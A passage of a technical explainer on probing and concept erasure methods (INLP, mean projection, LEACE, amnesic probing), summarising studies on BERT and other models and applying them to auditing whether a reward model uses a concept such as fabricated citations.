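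An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the original text does, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, even though no computation can create mutual information. A network's layers can also create usable information. Suppose two entries of h are each +1 or −1 at random, and the concept is present when they are equal. Linear probes extract 0 bits about the concept from the two entries, while a small neural network extracts the full 1 bit. If the next layer multiplies the entries and stores the product, linear probes can extract the full bit too.

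This is why the definition of "decodable" specifies a kind of probe. Adding a baseline can make the definition more precise. *Conditional probing* (2021) builds on the framework of Xu and colleagues to measure usable information beyond what a baseline provides. An auditor could use the length and style of the answer as the baseline.

The definition also connects the probe with the reward head. Take a probe σ(v·h + c) and suppose that a share p of the answers has the concept. With v = 0, the best probe predicts p for every answer. The slope of its loss with respect to v at that point is

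−p(1 − p)Δμ

The loss is convex in v and c, so if this slope is zero, no other weights do better. Linear probes of this kind therefore get usable information from h exactly when Δμ is not zero. For a reader that sees only the reward r and predicts with σ(a·r + c), the slope with respect to a is −p(1 − p)(w·Δμ), so this reader gets usable information exactly when the reward gap w·Δμ is not zero. In the invented medical case, linear probes get nearly one bit of usable information about fabrication from the hidden state, but this reader gets none from the reward.

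This comparison covers only the last step of the reward model. At a middle layer, usable information measures what the best predictor in a class could extract, but the layers above compute one fixed function, which may not use that information. Selectivity has the same limit, because researchers calculate it from hidden states and labels, not from the network's output.

### Concepts that a network encodes without needing them

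To show that networks encode unneeded information, researchers need a task for which a concept is known to be useless. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) creates one by filtering the data used to train networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, the paper keeps only the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences are in the past tense. Since tense never varies in these pairs, it can't help a network choose the right answer.

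They trained one set of networks on these pairs and another on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. Then they froze the networks and trained a probe, a small neural network with 200 hidden units, to tell past from present tense on a separate set of sentences. They repeated the experiment with pairs whose subject was always singular, and again with pairs whose object was always singular. The probe accuracies below are for an encoder that averages the hidden states over a sentence. Guessing gets 50 percent.

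| Concept | Concept varies in training | Concept constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Three other encoders gave similar results, with no drop larger than 2.7 points. Memorised words can't explain these results, because the words that carried the label in the probe's test sentences, such as the verbs for tense, never carried it in the training sentences.

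Most of the information about tense came from GloVe word vectors, which the networks had received before training. These vectors are built from statistics about which words occur together in a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the averaging encoder from random vectors instead and trained it on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. A researcher who probed only the finished network could easily have concluded that it learned most of this information from the inference task.

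Random vectors did not remove the effect entirely. Probes trained with them still got 63.8 percent on tense when it varied in training and 63.1 percent when it did not. Imperfect filtering may be one reason. The automatic rules for tense agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 89 percent of the time, so some present-tense pairs probably got past the filter. Verbs other than the main one could also have any tense.

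A second experiment avoids these problems by using artificial data. The inputs are strings of the letters a and b, up to 30 letters long, and one string implies another if both start with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at random positions after the first letter, according to four different rules, and trained a network on 20,000 pairs for each rule. The network solved the task perfectly every time. They then trained a probe to detect from the hidden state whether a string contained a c.

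| Where c appears in the training data | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| In a random half of the strings | 90.3 |
| In first strings that start with a | 93.6 |
| In all strings that start with a | 91.1 |
| In both strings whenever the answer is "implied" | 100.0 |

In the random case, the network still encoded the letter well enough for a probe to find it 90 percent of the time. This case is closest to fabricated citations that labelers never check, provided that nothing they do notice is correlated with fabrication.

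Ravichander and colleagues then tried to remove the information by adding a second classifier that looked for the letter c during training and rewarding the network for defeating it. In the random case, this classifier's accuracy fell to roughly chance, but a new probe trained afterwards still scored at least 94 percent. Networks with smaller hidden states encoded less about the letter, while the size of the probe made little consistent difference. If that pattern holds for large models, a reward model with 4,096 entries in its hidden state has plenty of room for information it doesn't need.

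These experiments show that a network can encode a concept that was useless in training, but they don't show that the concept has no effect on the network's output. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still change its answer when given a present-tense one, because nothing in training taught it to ignore tense. To test for such an effect, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by erasing tense from the hidden states and measuring how the output changes, as amnesic probing does.

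### What a reward model inherits from pretraining

A reward model starts from a whole pretrained language model, which carries over much more than the word vectors in the tense experiment did. Predicting the next token requires many concepts that human preferences may never reward.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models learn to track truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to claim later that the earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, about 2 percent of the events with a definite label were false, but two events from the same article were both false about twice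 as often as chance would predict.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the idea on tiny transformers. Each training example named a subject and its attribute, such as a country and its capital, and then another subject and attribute. With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that knows which case it is in can reduce its loss on the second attribute by

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

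A true/false label carries 1 bit of information when half the examples are true and only 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. Even with 99 percent true examples, a one-layer model learned to separate true from false. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and a linear probe for truth began to work after about 7,500 batches.

Ravfogel and colleagues traced the mechanism in a simplified version of the model. The model adds the attribute it has stored for the subject and subtracts the one in the text. If the two match, they cancel and leave a shorter vector, which makes the next prediction more confident after normalisation. GPT-2's confidence neurons do the reverse, lengthening the vector to make the prediction less confident. A linear probe can separate true from false only after normalisation.

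Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possible way for models to represent truth, and large models may do so by other means. But Llama-3-8B does behave as the hypothesis predicts. The probability it gave to the correct answer to a factual prompt was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones.

Later training seems to leave the encoding of truth largely intact. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, fitted truth probes to the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and applied them unchanged to its instruction-tuned version. On six sets of statements, these probes were between 2.3 percentage points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than probes fitted to the tuned model itself. But the direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed a great deal. Removing the tuned model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of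 harmful requests from 98 to 1 percent, while removing the pretrained model's direction from the tuned model only cut them to 95 percent. Tuning teaches a model when to refuse, which would explain the change.

These are chat models, but the loss for reward models gives a reason to expect something similar. For one comparison, let d be the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. The gradient of the loss −log σ(d) with respect to the final hidden states is

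−(1 − σ(d)) w for the preferred response, and +(1 − σ(d)) w for the rejected one

Training therefore pushes the two hidden states apart along w. A truth signal in directions orthogonal to w does not affect the loss, so training puts no direct pressure on it. The signal can still change as a side effect unless developers freeze the lower layers, because the same weights in those layers produce all the entries of h.

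Concepts inherited from pretraining can also affect the reward score, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the reward head ignores them. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", more than those built on Meta's Llama, which favoured words about individual achievement and freedom. The pretrained language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

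Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, using the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank for about the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. It largely disappeared only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. In another pair of reward models, trained by a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, a large difference remained after more than 630,000 comparisons.

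## Erasing a concept and measuring the change in output

Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses a concept by erasing it from the hidden states and measuring how the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) named the test and gave it a fixed procedure. If a language model relies on part of speech to predict words, erasing part of speech should make its predictions worse.

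### The procedure and its controls

Amnesic probing has five steps:

1. Run labelled text through the model and save the hidden states at one layer.
2. Fit a linear probe for the concept.
3. Remove from every hidden state its component along the probe's weights.
4. Fit a new probe to the changed hidden states and remove its direction too. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
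5. Run the model again with all these removals applied at that layer, let the remaining layers finish, and compare the output with the original.

For a probe with weights v, step 3 replaces h with

h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v

Now v·h′ = 0 for every text, so the old probe always gives the same answer. A probe for a concept with k labels has k weight vectors, and the step removes all k directions. Elazar and colleagues repeated the step until a new probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of the majority rate, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

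Steps 2 to 4 are an older method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced to remove gender from word vectors. INLP repeats the removal because a new probe can often still find the concept along another direction. On GloVe vectors for words with strong male or female associations, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 percent to 49.3 percent after 35 rounds, but a small neural network still recovered gender 85 percent of the time.

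Deleting part of a hidden state can lower a model's accuracy whatever that part encodes, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. The first removes as many random directions as the erasure removed. If this does as much damage, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the concept. The second erases the concept, adds the correct label to each hidden state as 32 extra numbers, and retrains the output layer to use them. If accuracy returns, losing the concept can explain the damage. If it doesn't, the erasure also removed something else.

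### Results on BERT

Elazar and colleagues applied the test to BERT-base, a language model with 12 layers and 768-entry hidden states, trained to fill in masked words from the context on both sides. In the main experiment, however, they left every word visible, so predicting a word mostly meant reproducing it, and BERT got 94 percent right. They erased concepts after the last layer, where only the output matrix remained to turn the hidden state into word scores, much as a reward head turns a hidden state into a reward.

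The table gives accuracies in percent. Without erasure, word prediction accuracy is 94.1 percent for the first three properties and 94.0 percent for the others, which use a different dataset. A dependency label states a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, such as subject or object.

| Property | Directions removed | Majority rate | Probe | Words, property erased | Words, random directions removed | Words, label given back |
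|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity type | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

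Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a concept that is decodable but not used. A probe detects the start of a phrase 85 percent of the time, yet erasing this information leaves word prediction at 94 percent, marginally higher than before. Barez and colleagues caution that a model's performance can also survive an erasure because the model holds redundant copies of the information or has another pathway. That is a serious worry at a middle layer, but here only the output matrix comes after the erasure, and it has no other source of information about the word. INLP may also remove more than the concept, but this matters little because extra damage would normally exaggerate an effect, not hide one.

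Elazar and colleagues found the result surprising because phrase boundaries are closely tied to the words that form a sentence. They suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information. The information in the last hidden state would then be left over, like the fabrication signal that layer 20 had already used in the earlier example.

Their experiments with masked words give this explanation some support. When BERT predicted masked words, erasing phrase starts did the most damage at layers 5 and 7, and erasing phrase ends did the most at layer 6, although the damage from erasing phrase starts was small. Even after the last layer, accuracy on masked words fell from 57.7 to 56.9 percent without phrase starts and to 56.2 percent without phrase ends. Random removal lowered accuracy by less than half a point in each case. So BERT's output matrix doesn't need phrase boundaries when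 the word is visible, but it may use them slightly when the word is masked.

Erasing coarse part of speech, by contrast, lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 percent, while removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7 percent. The errors were also the kind expected from losing part of speech. When words were masked, accuracy fell from 82 to 17 percent on determiners such as "the" and from 78 to 4 percent on conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. After the erasure, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and", and "final" in place of "a". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before and 3,982 times after.

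Erasing a concept does not always matter most at the layer where the concept is easiest to decode. When the words are visible, a probe recovers coarse part of speech from every layer with more than 80 percent accuracy, but erasing it reduces word prediction most at layer 11, by 41 points.

### How much the table supports

The dependency result is much weaker than its 87-point drop suggests. INLP removed 738 directions from vectors with only 768 entries. Removing 738 random directions cuts word prediction accuracy to 12.3 percent, so only 5 points of the drop exceed the effect of random removal.

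Giving the dependency label back restores accuracy to 73.8 percent, but a label with 41 possible values can't identify a word by itself. Much of the recovery must come from information that survived the erasure but that the original output weights couldn't use. Retraining the output layer without the label would show how much. Attaching the label without erasing anything also raises accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so full recovery would mean exceeding the original accuracy by that amount. By that standard, fine part of speech doesn't fully recover either.

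Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction. They report a rank correlation of 0.085 (printed as 8.5) with a p-value of 0.871. With only six properties, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The result also depends heavily on which properties are included and how probes are scored. Calculated from the table, the correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in word prediction is −0.09. It rises to 0.60 without the dependency row, and to 0.77 if all six properties are kept but each probe is measured by its margin over the majority rate.

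These numbers don't show a real correlation, because the losses also depend on how many directions INLP removed, which varies from 22 to 738. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance for the same reason. Still, the phrase boundaries alone show that high probe accuracy does not imply that the model uses the property.

### Erasing the probe's direction in two coordinates

INLP's basic step can miss part of a concept and damage something else, as the earlier example h = (z + n, n) shows, where z marks the concept, n is noise and v = (1, −1) is the perfect probe. Since v·h = z and v·v = 2, removing the probe's direction gives

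h′ = (z + n, n) − (z/2)(1, −1) = (n + z/2, n + z/2)

The old probe now outputs zero for every text, but half of z has moved into the second entry, which contained none of it before.

The head (1, 1) is orthogonal to the probe, so its score is still z + 2n after the erasure. Its reward gap is still 2, but an auditor who looked for a change in score would wrongly conclude that it ignores the concept. The head (0, −1) responded only to noise before the erasure. It now scores −n − z/2, which gives it a reward gap of −1.

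INLP would continue, because a new probe can still predict z from n + z/2 better than chance. The second probe must lie along (1, 1), the only direction left, and removing it turns every hidden state into (0, 0). All heads then give constant scores, including the one that never responded to the concept. Removing two random directions would do the same, so the auditor could tell from the random control not to draw a conclusion. The dependency labels in BERT come close to this situation.

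### Mean projection and LEACE

Mean projection removes the mean difference Δμ instead of the probe's weights:

h′ = h − (Δμ·h / Δμ·Δμ) Δμ

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed mean projection as a replacement for INLP. They point out that INLP's usual classifier, a support vector machine, sets its direction from the examples near the border between the classes and largely ignores those in the interior. Removing that direction can leave most of the two classes as separate as before. Mean projection removes the direction between the class means, which depends on every example, though a few extreme ones can skew it. On the gender task, one mean projection had the same effect as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP.

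Haghighatkhah and colleagues also found evidence that many of INLP's extra rounds act like random removal. INLP improved the word vectors' scores on a word-similarity test and two tests of gender associations more than mean projection did. Adding random projections after the mean projection produced the same improvements.

In the two-coordinate example, Δμ = (2, 0), so mean projection sets the first entry to zero and returns (0, n). This removes the concept, but it also removes the first entry's noise, which is unrelated to the concept. One could rebuild that noise from the second entry, which still contains n.

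The method LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this. The paper that introduced it, *LEACE* (2023), gives the formula

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average hidden state over all texts. The matrix W, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ, rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part of the rescaled vector that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from h.

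For a yes-or-no concept the formula simplifies. With the least-squares probe v = Σ⁻¹Δμ, it becomes

r(h) = h − [v·(h − μ) / (v·Δμ)] Δμ

LEACE therefore uses the probe to estimate how much of the concept is present and subtracts that amount along the mean difference. INLP uses the probe's weights for both the estimate and the direction of subtraction. In the example, the probe outputs z, v·Δμ is 2, and the correction is (z/2)(2, 0) = (z, 0). Subtracting this leaves (n, n).

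| Erasure | Hidden state | Score of head (1, 1) | Its gap | Score of head (0, −1) | Its gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (z + n, n) | z + 2n | 2 | −n | 0 |
| Probe direction, one round | (n + z/2, n + z/2) | z + 2n | 2 | −n − z/2 | −1 |
| Probe directions, two rounds | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean projection | (0, n) | n | 0 | −n | 0 |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 2n | 0 | −n | 0 |

LEACE gives the correct result for both heads. It removes exactly z from the score of (1, 1) and leaves the score of (0, −1) unchanged. Mean projection also gives the correct result for both, but it changes the score of (1, 1) by z + n, which overstates the effect on individual answers. The paper *LEACE* uses the same example with the coordinates swapped and n equal to +1 or −1. In that version, the average squared change to the hidden state is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE.

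These formulas also show what erasure can reveal about a linear reward head. If the auditor applies each method once, right before the head, the score r = w·h + b changes by

- −(w·v)(v·h) / (v·v) for removing the probe direction
- −(w·Δμ)(Δμ·h) / (Δμ·Δμ) for mean projection
- −(w·Δμ)(v·(h − μ)) / (v·Δμ) for LEACE

Removing the probe direction changes the score by an amount that depends on w·v, and so on the cosine between the probe and the head, which can mislead for the reasons given earlier. With mean projection and LEACE, the change depends on the reward gap w·Δμ. In the invented medical case this gap is zero, so neither method would change any score, which the auditor already knew from the two averages of 2.3. Erasure gives new information only at earlier layers, because the layers that follow are nonlinear and no simple formula predicts how the score will change.

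### What LEACE guarantees

As shown earlier, a logistic probe gets no usable information about a yes-or-no concept when Δμ is zero. *LEACE* extends this to any number of labels and any convex loss, proving that no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess if the average hidden state is the same for every label. The proof replaces each hidden state with the average for its label, which can't raise a linear predictor's expected loss when the loss is convex. If the averages are equal, the predictor then gets the same input every time and can only make a constant guess. The converse also holds, so an erasure prevents every linear probe from beating the best constant guess exactly when it makes the averages equal.

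Mean projection also makes them equal and has the same guarantee. Of all linear maps plus a constant that do this, LEACE changes the hidden states least in average squared distance.

INLP has no such guarantee after a fixed number of rounds. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used it to erase information about whether an answer was correct from the hidden states of five language models. After 32 rounds, the AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.73 for a Llama model and from 0.91 to 0.75 for a Qwen model, still well above chance. RLACE, which uses optimisation to search for the most damaging projection, lowered the AUROC to about 0.5 for all five models.

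LEACE's guarantee is exact only on the data used to fit it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that on new data the leftover difference between the averages, in squared length after rescaling, grows with d/n, the number of entries divided by the number of examples. The auditor in the medical case has 2,000 answers and 4,096 entries, so d/n is about 2. LEACE would erase fabrication perfectly from the fitted answers but perhaps poorly from others. A probe trained and tested on the fitted answers must score 0.5, so it would not reveal this problem. For its experiments on large language models, *LEACE* fitted the erasure on about 4.2 million tokens.

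Equal averages over the whole sample also don't imply equal averages within its parts. A study by He and colleagues used vectors that image models computed from 19,237 chest X-rays. Of the X-rays showing a chest tube, 88 percent also show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of the rest. After LEACE erased the tube concept from the vectors, classifiers could still detect a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure also made a collapsed lung harder to predict with a linear classifier, because any linear score now has the same average for X-rays with and without a tube.

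He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If two labels are associated, any erasure that equalises the averages for the first label, both overall and within each group of the second, also removes all linear signal for the second. Correlated qualities can therefore distort an auditor's test. If answers with fabricated citations are also longer, erasing fabrication removes part of the signal for length, and that alone may change the reward.

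The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear functions of the erased vectors, and the rest of a network is nonlinear. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that even a linear classifier trained on erased vectors can leak a yes-or-no concept through its predictions if it has more than two classes. With only two classes, the leak has an upper bound.

### Three methods compared on BERT

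Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated half of the original BERT experiment with all three methods. They tested dependency labels and fine and coarse part of speech, keeping the words visible and erasing each concept after the last layer. Each cell below gives word-prediction accuracy after erasing the concept, then after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy without erasure is 94.1 percent.

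| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

INLP removed 779, 765 and 240 directions for the three properties. Mean projection and LEACE removed 41, 45 and 12, one per label. New probes fitted after either of these smaller edits scored at most 3.5 points above the majority rate, so both methods had erased nearly all that a linear probe could find.

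With mean projection and LEACE, erasing a property always lowered accuracy much more than removing random directions did, and giving the label back restored accuracy to almost 97 percent in every case. So BERT's output matrix does use all three properties, but less than the original experiment suggested. The loss from erasing coarse part of speech falls from 32 points in that experiment to 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. Erasing dependency labels caused the largest loss in the original INLP experiment, but with LEACE it causes a loss of 7 points, compared with 23 for fine part of speech.

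For INLP, random removal did more damage than the erasure on two of the three properties, so Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP can't establish a causal link there. But the random control was too harsh. INLP's directions overlap, and removing the 779 for dependency labels still left 110 of the 739 independent dimensions in the test data. Random directions almost never overlap this way, so removing 779 of them erases all 768 dimensions, and BERT then predicts the same word every time. The 4.7 percent in the table is the accuracy of that constant prediction. Elazar and colleagues got the same figure with masked words when they removed 820 directions, whether random or chosen by INLP.

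The comparison's reported numbers come from single runs, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say that repeated runs looked similar. They also had no access to the data for phrase boundaries, so they could not run the same test on the original experiment's most striking result. They expected little from that test because INLP had shown no clear effect there, but that lack of effect is relevant to whether networks carry concepts they don't use.

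*LEACE* repeats the experiment, erasing 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. An auditor looking for where BERT relies on part of speech would therefore pick a different layer depending on the method.

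### Erasing a concept from every layer

A concept erased from one layer can become recoverable again in the next. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) applied LEACE to an early layer to remove a measure of an object's spatial extent. A new linear probe at that layer then explained essentially none of the variation in this measure, compared with 90 percent before. One attention step later, a linear probe could recover the measure almost as well as in the untouched model.

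*LEACE* uses concept scrubbing to erase a concept at every layer. The procedure fits an erasure at the first layer, applies it, passes the changed hidden states to the next layer, and repeats the process at each later layer. INLP removes so much that applying it at many layers would reduce the output to gibberish.

The paper scrubbed part of speech from seven language models with 160 million to 30 billion parameters and measured prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. Scrubbing with LEACE raised LLaMA 30B's loss from 0.62 to 1.96, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.62. With SAL, an orthogonal projection equivalent to mean projection for a yes-or-no concept, the loss rose to 3.16. The difference between mean projection and LEACE was small in the single-layer test but becomes large when the edits accumulate over a whole network.

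For Pythia 12B, even LEACE raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20. A model that guessed from word frequencies alone would have a loss of 2.66 on the same text. Losing part-of-speech information can't by itself make a model worse than that, so some of the damage probably came from hidden states unlike any the later layers received in training.

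## Why an ablation can give the wrong verdict

An ablation gives a false "ignored" verdict when it leaves the output unchanged even though the model uses the concept, and a false "used" verdict when it changes the output even though the model does not use the concept. Both errors are common enough that an auditor needs to test the ablation itself before interpreting its effect on the output.

### The concept survives in other directions

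The most common ablation removes a single probe direction from one layer. To find out what this leaves behind, Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small four-layer networks of five kinds: a transformer, two versions of a newer design called Mamba, and two older recurrent networks. They learned three tasks:

- Parity: report whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
- S₃: track the order of three objects as they are rearranged step by step.
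- Dyck-2: report how deeply the brackets in a sequence are nested.

The probes tested for the same quantity that the networks had to output, so the networks had to use it somewhere. This makes these tasks a good test of the ablation.

Jiang removed the probe's direction and then ran the refit check, training a new probe on the edited hidden states. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. When a probe had several directions, removing all of them did not stop a new probe from recovering the concept either.

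Jiang explains this with a hidden state that contains the same value twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first entry, removing its direction gives (0, y), and a new probe reads y from the second entry. If the later layers also read the first entry, the model fails even though the second still contains y. If they read the second, the model's output doesn't change. Neither result shows whether the model needs y. On Dyck-2, removing one direction reduced the networks' accuracy by close to a third, while the refitted probe did as well as before.

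Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 of the 128 dimensions. The relative drop is the accuracy lost divided by the original margin over chance, so 1 means that the network is reduced to guessing. On Parity and S₃, removing a single direction caused a relative drop of at most 0.049. Removing the INLP subspace caused a drop of between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of network and task, while removing a random subspace of the same size caused a drop of at most 0.039. An auditor who relied on the single-direction test would have concluded that the networks do not use the quantity they were trained to output.

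The contrast may be less sharp than it appears from these figures. An appendix to the paper reports that removing a single direction caused drops on Parity of 19 percent for Mamba and 32 percent for the transformer, but doesn't explain why these differ from the main result. The larger erasure was also often incomplete. In seven of the ten combinations, at least one run reached the 100-direction limit before a new probe fell to chance. On Dyck-2 every combination reached the limit, and removing 100 random directions caused drops of 0.31 to 0.64. Jiang therefore compares the Dyck-2 results at 32 directions, where the transformer's drop was 0.83 after removing the probe's directions and 0.04 after removing random ones.

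Mamba on Parity was the exception among the ten, with an average drop of 0.46. In one of its four runs, removing only 23 directions with INLP brought a new probe down to 51.4 percent accuracy, where guessing gets 50, yet the network lost no accuracy. The edit came after the last layer, so only the final normalisation and the output layer could use whatever remained. The network may have kept its accuracy because normalisation made the information linear again, as it did for truth in the simplified model of Ravfogel and colleagues.

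Complete erasure is harder in larger models. Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained models with 768-entry hidden states, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, and allowed up to 256 directions to be removed. On Parity, erasure reduced performance by 0.71 and 0.89, while removing random subspaces reduced it by 0.024 and 0.013. But only 4 of 16 runs across both models and two tasks reached chance. Jiang therefore treats the drops as lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure. They are lower bounds on the concept's importance only if the removed directions contained nothing else that the model depends on.

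The choice of layer matters too. The table shows relative drops, in percent, from removing a single direction on Dyck-2.

| Model | Layer where the probe is best | Drop there | Layer with the largest drop | Drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6 | 7 | 30.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8 | 9 | 21.2 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7 | 19 | 46.3 |

An auditor who ablated Mamba-130M only at the layer where the probe works best would have found almost no effect on Dyck-2. However, the largest drops have standard deviations of about 20 points across runs, and for Pythia-160M on Parity and S₃, the layer where the probe works best is also the one where ablation causes the largest drop.

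Fitting a probe can also produce a direction that hardly matters. Researchers often rescale each entry of h to the same variance before fitting. Converting the weights back to the original scale divides each one by its entry's standard deviation, so entries that barely vary get large weights. For Mamba-130M on Parity, the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one, and removing it reduced performance by 0.02 percent. Jiang interprets single-direction results only if the probe's direction carries at least three times the variance of a random one.

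*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much information about language identity can survive an ablation in much larger models. It used mathematics problems in eleven languages to estimate the directions that separate the languages in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Removing ten of these directions reduced the original probe's accuracy to between 24 and 36 percent in three of the models, but retrained probes stayed above 99.7 percent at every layer and setting tested.

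Ten directions can contain all the differences between eleven averages, so this edit should defeat every linear probe on the data used to estimate the directions. But Punglia and colleagues estimated them on one set of problems and probed another. With only 250 problems per language, small differences between the averages probably remained, as they can after LEACE. An auditor should therefore run the refit check on new texts as well as on the texts used to fit the erasure.

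### The model reads a second copy

Some tests change a concept instead of removing it. They edit the hidden state until a probe outputs a different value, then run the remaining layers. If the model stores the concept twice, the probe may use one copy while the later layers use the other. The edit then changes the probe's output but not the model's.

In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) looked for such copies in BERT. They split its 768-entry vectors in half and estimated how much information each half contains about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The estimates were 2.2 nats for the first half (a nat is about 1.44 bits), 2.6 for the second and only 2.7 for the whole vector, so most of the information must be present in both halves.

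Their remedy is the dropout probe, which is trained with a random part of its input set to zero in each batch. The probe therefore cannot rely on a single copy of the concept and learns to use all of them. An edit guided by this probe then changes every copy.

They tested the method on sentences with two readings, such as "I saw the men and the women were tall", followed by a question asking who was tall. In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, edits guided by ordinary probes had small or noisy effects, in line with earlier work that had found no use of syntax. Edits guided by dropout probes clearly shifted the answers toward the chosen reading, although dropout made the probes less accurate.

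A larger effect could just mean that the edit disturbed more of the vector. But when Tucker and colleagues edited the hidden states toward the correct reading of harder sentences, the model answered better, which a random disturbance would be unlikely to cause. In two other BERT models, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, even edits made with dropout probes never changed a probability by more than one percentage point. Those models gave the same answer to every test sentence, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect.

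Copies of the concept can also sit outside the edited layer or token, where a refit check on the edited vector cannot detect them. Components that are normally inactive may also take over when a researcher disables another one, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* For a reward model, copies at other tokens matter most when the edit is at a middle layer, because editing the last token leaves the earlier tokens unchanged and attention can copy the concept from them again.

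### The erasure removes something else

A probe for one concept often also relies on correlated concepts, so removing the probe's direction can damage a model that never used the concept being tested. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can rely on correlated features even when the concept's own features would give it perfect accuracy. Their proof covers probes trained to leave the widest possible margin between the two classes. Such a probe gives weight to other features if they help separate the examples closest to the boundary, because using them widens the margin.

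A reward head that responds only to length shows the effect. Let h = (m, c), where m is +1 for long answers and −1 for short ones, and c is +1 for fabricated citations and −1 for real ones. The score is r = m. Suppose that 80 percent of the answers with fabricated citations are long, 80 percent of those with real citations are short, and the fitted probe has weights (1, 1). Removing its direction changes the score to

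r′ = (m − c)/2

After the ablation, long answers score 1 if their citations are real and 0 if they are fabricated. Fabrication did not affect the head's scores before the ablation.

LEACE has the same problem. With equal numbers of real and fabricated citations, the correlation between m and c is 0.6, and LEACE changes the score to m − 0.6c. This makes the average reward the same for real and fabricated citations, even though the original difference came entirely from length. If the auditor fits LEACE on answers where length and fabrication are uncorrelated, it removes only c and the score stays at m.

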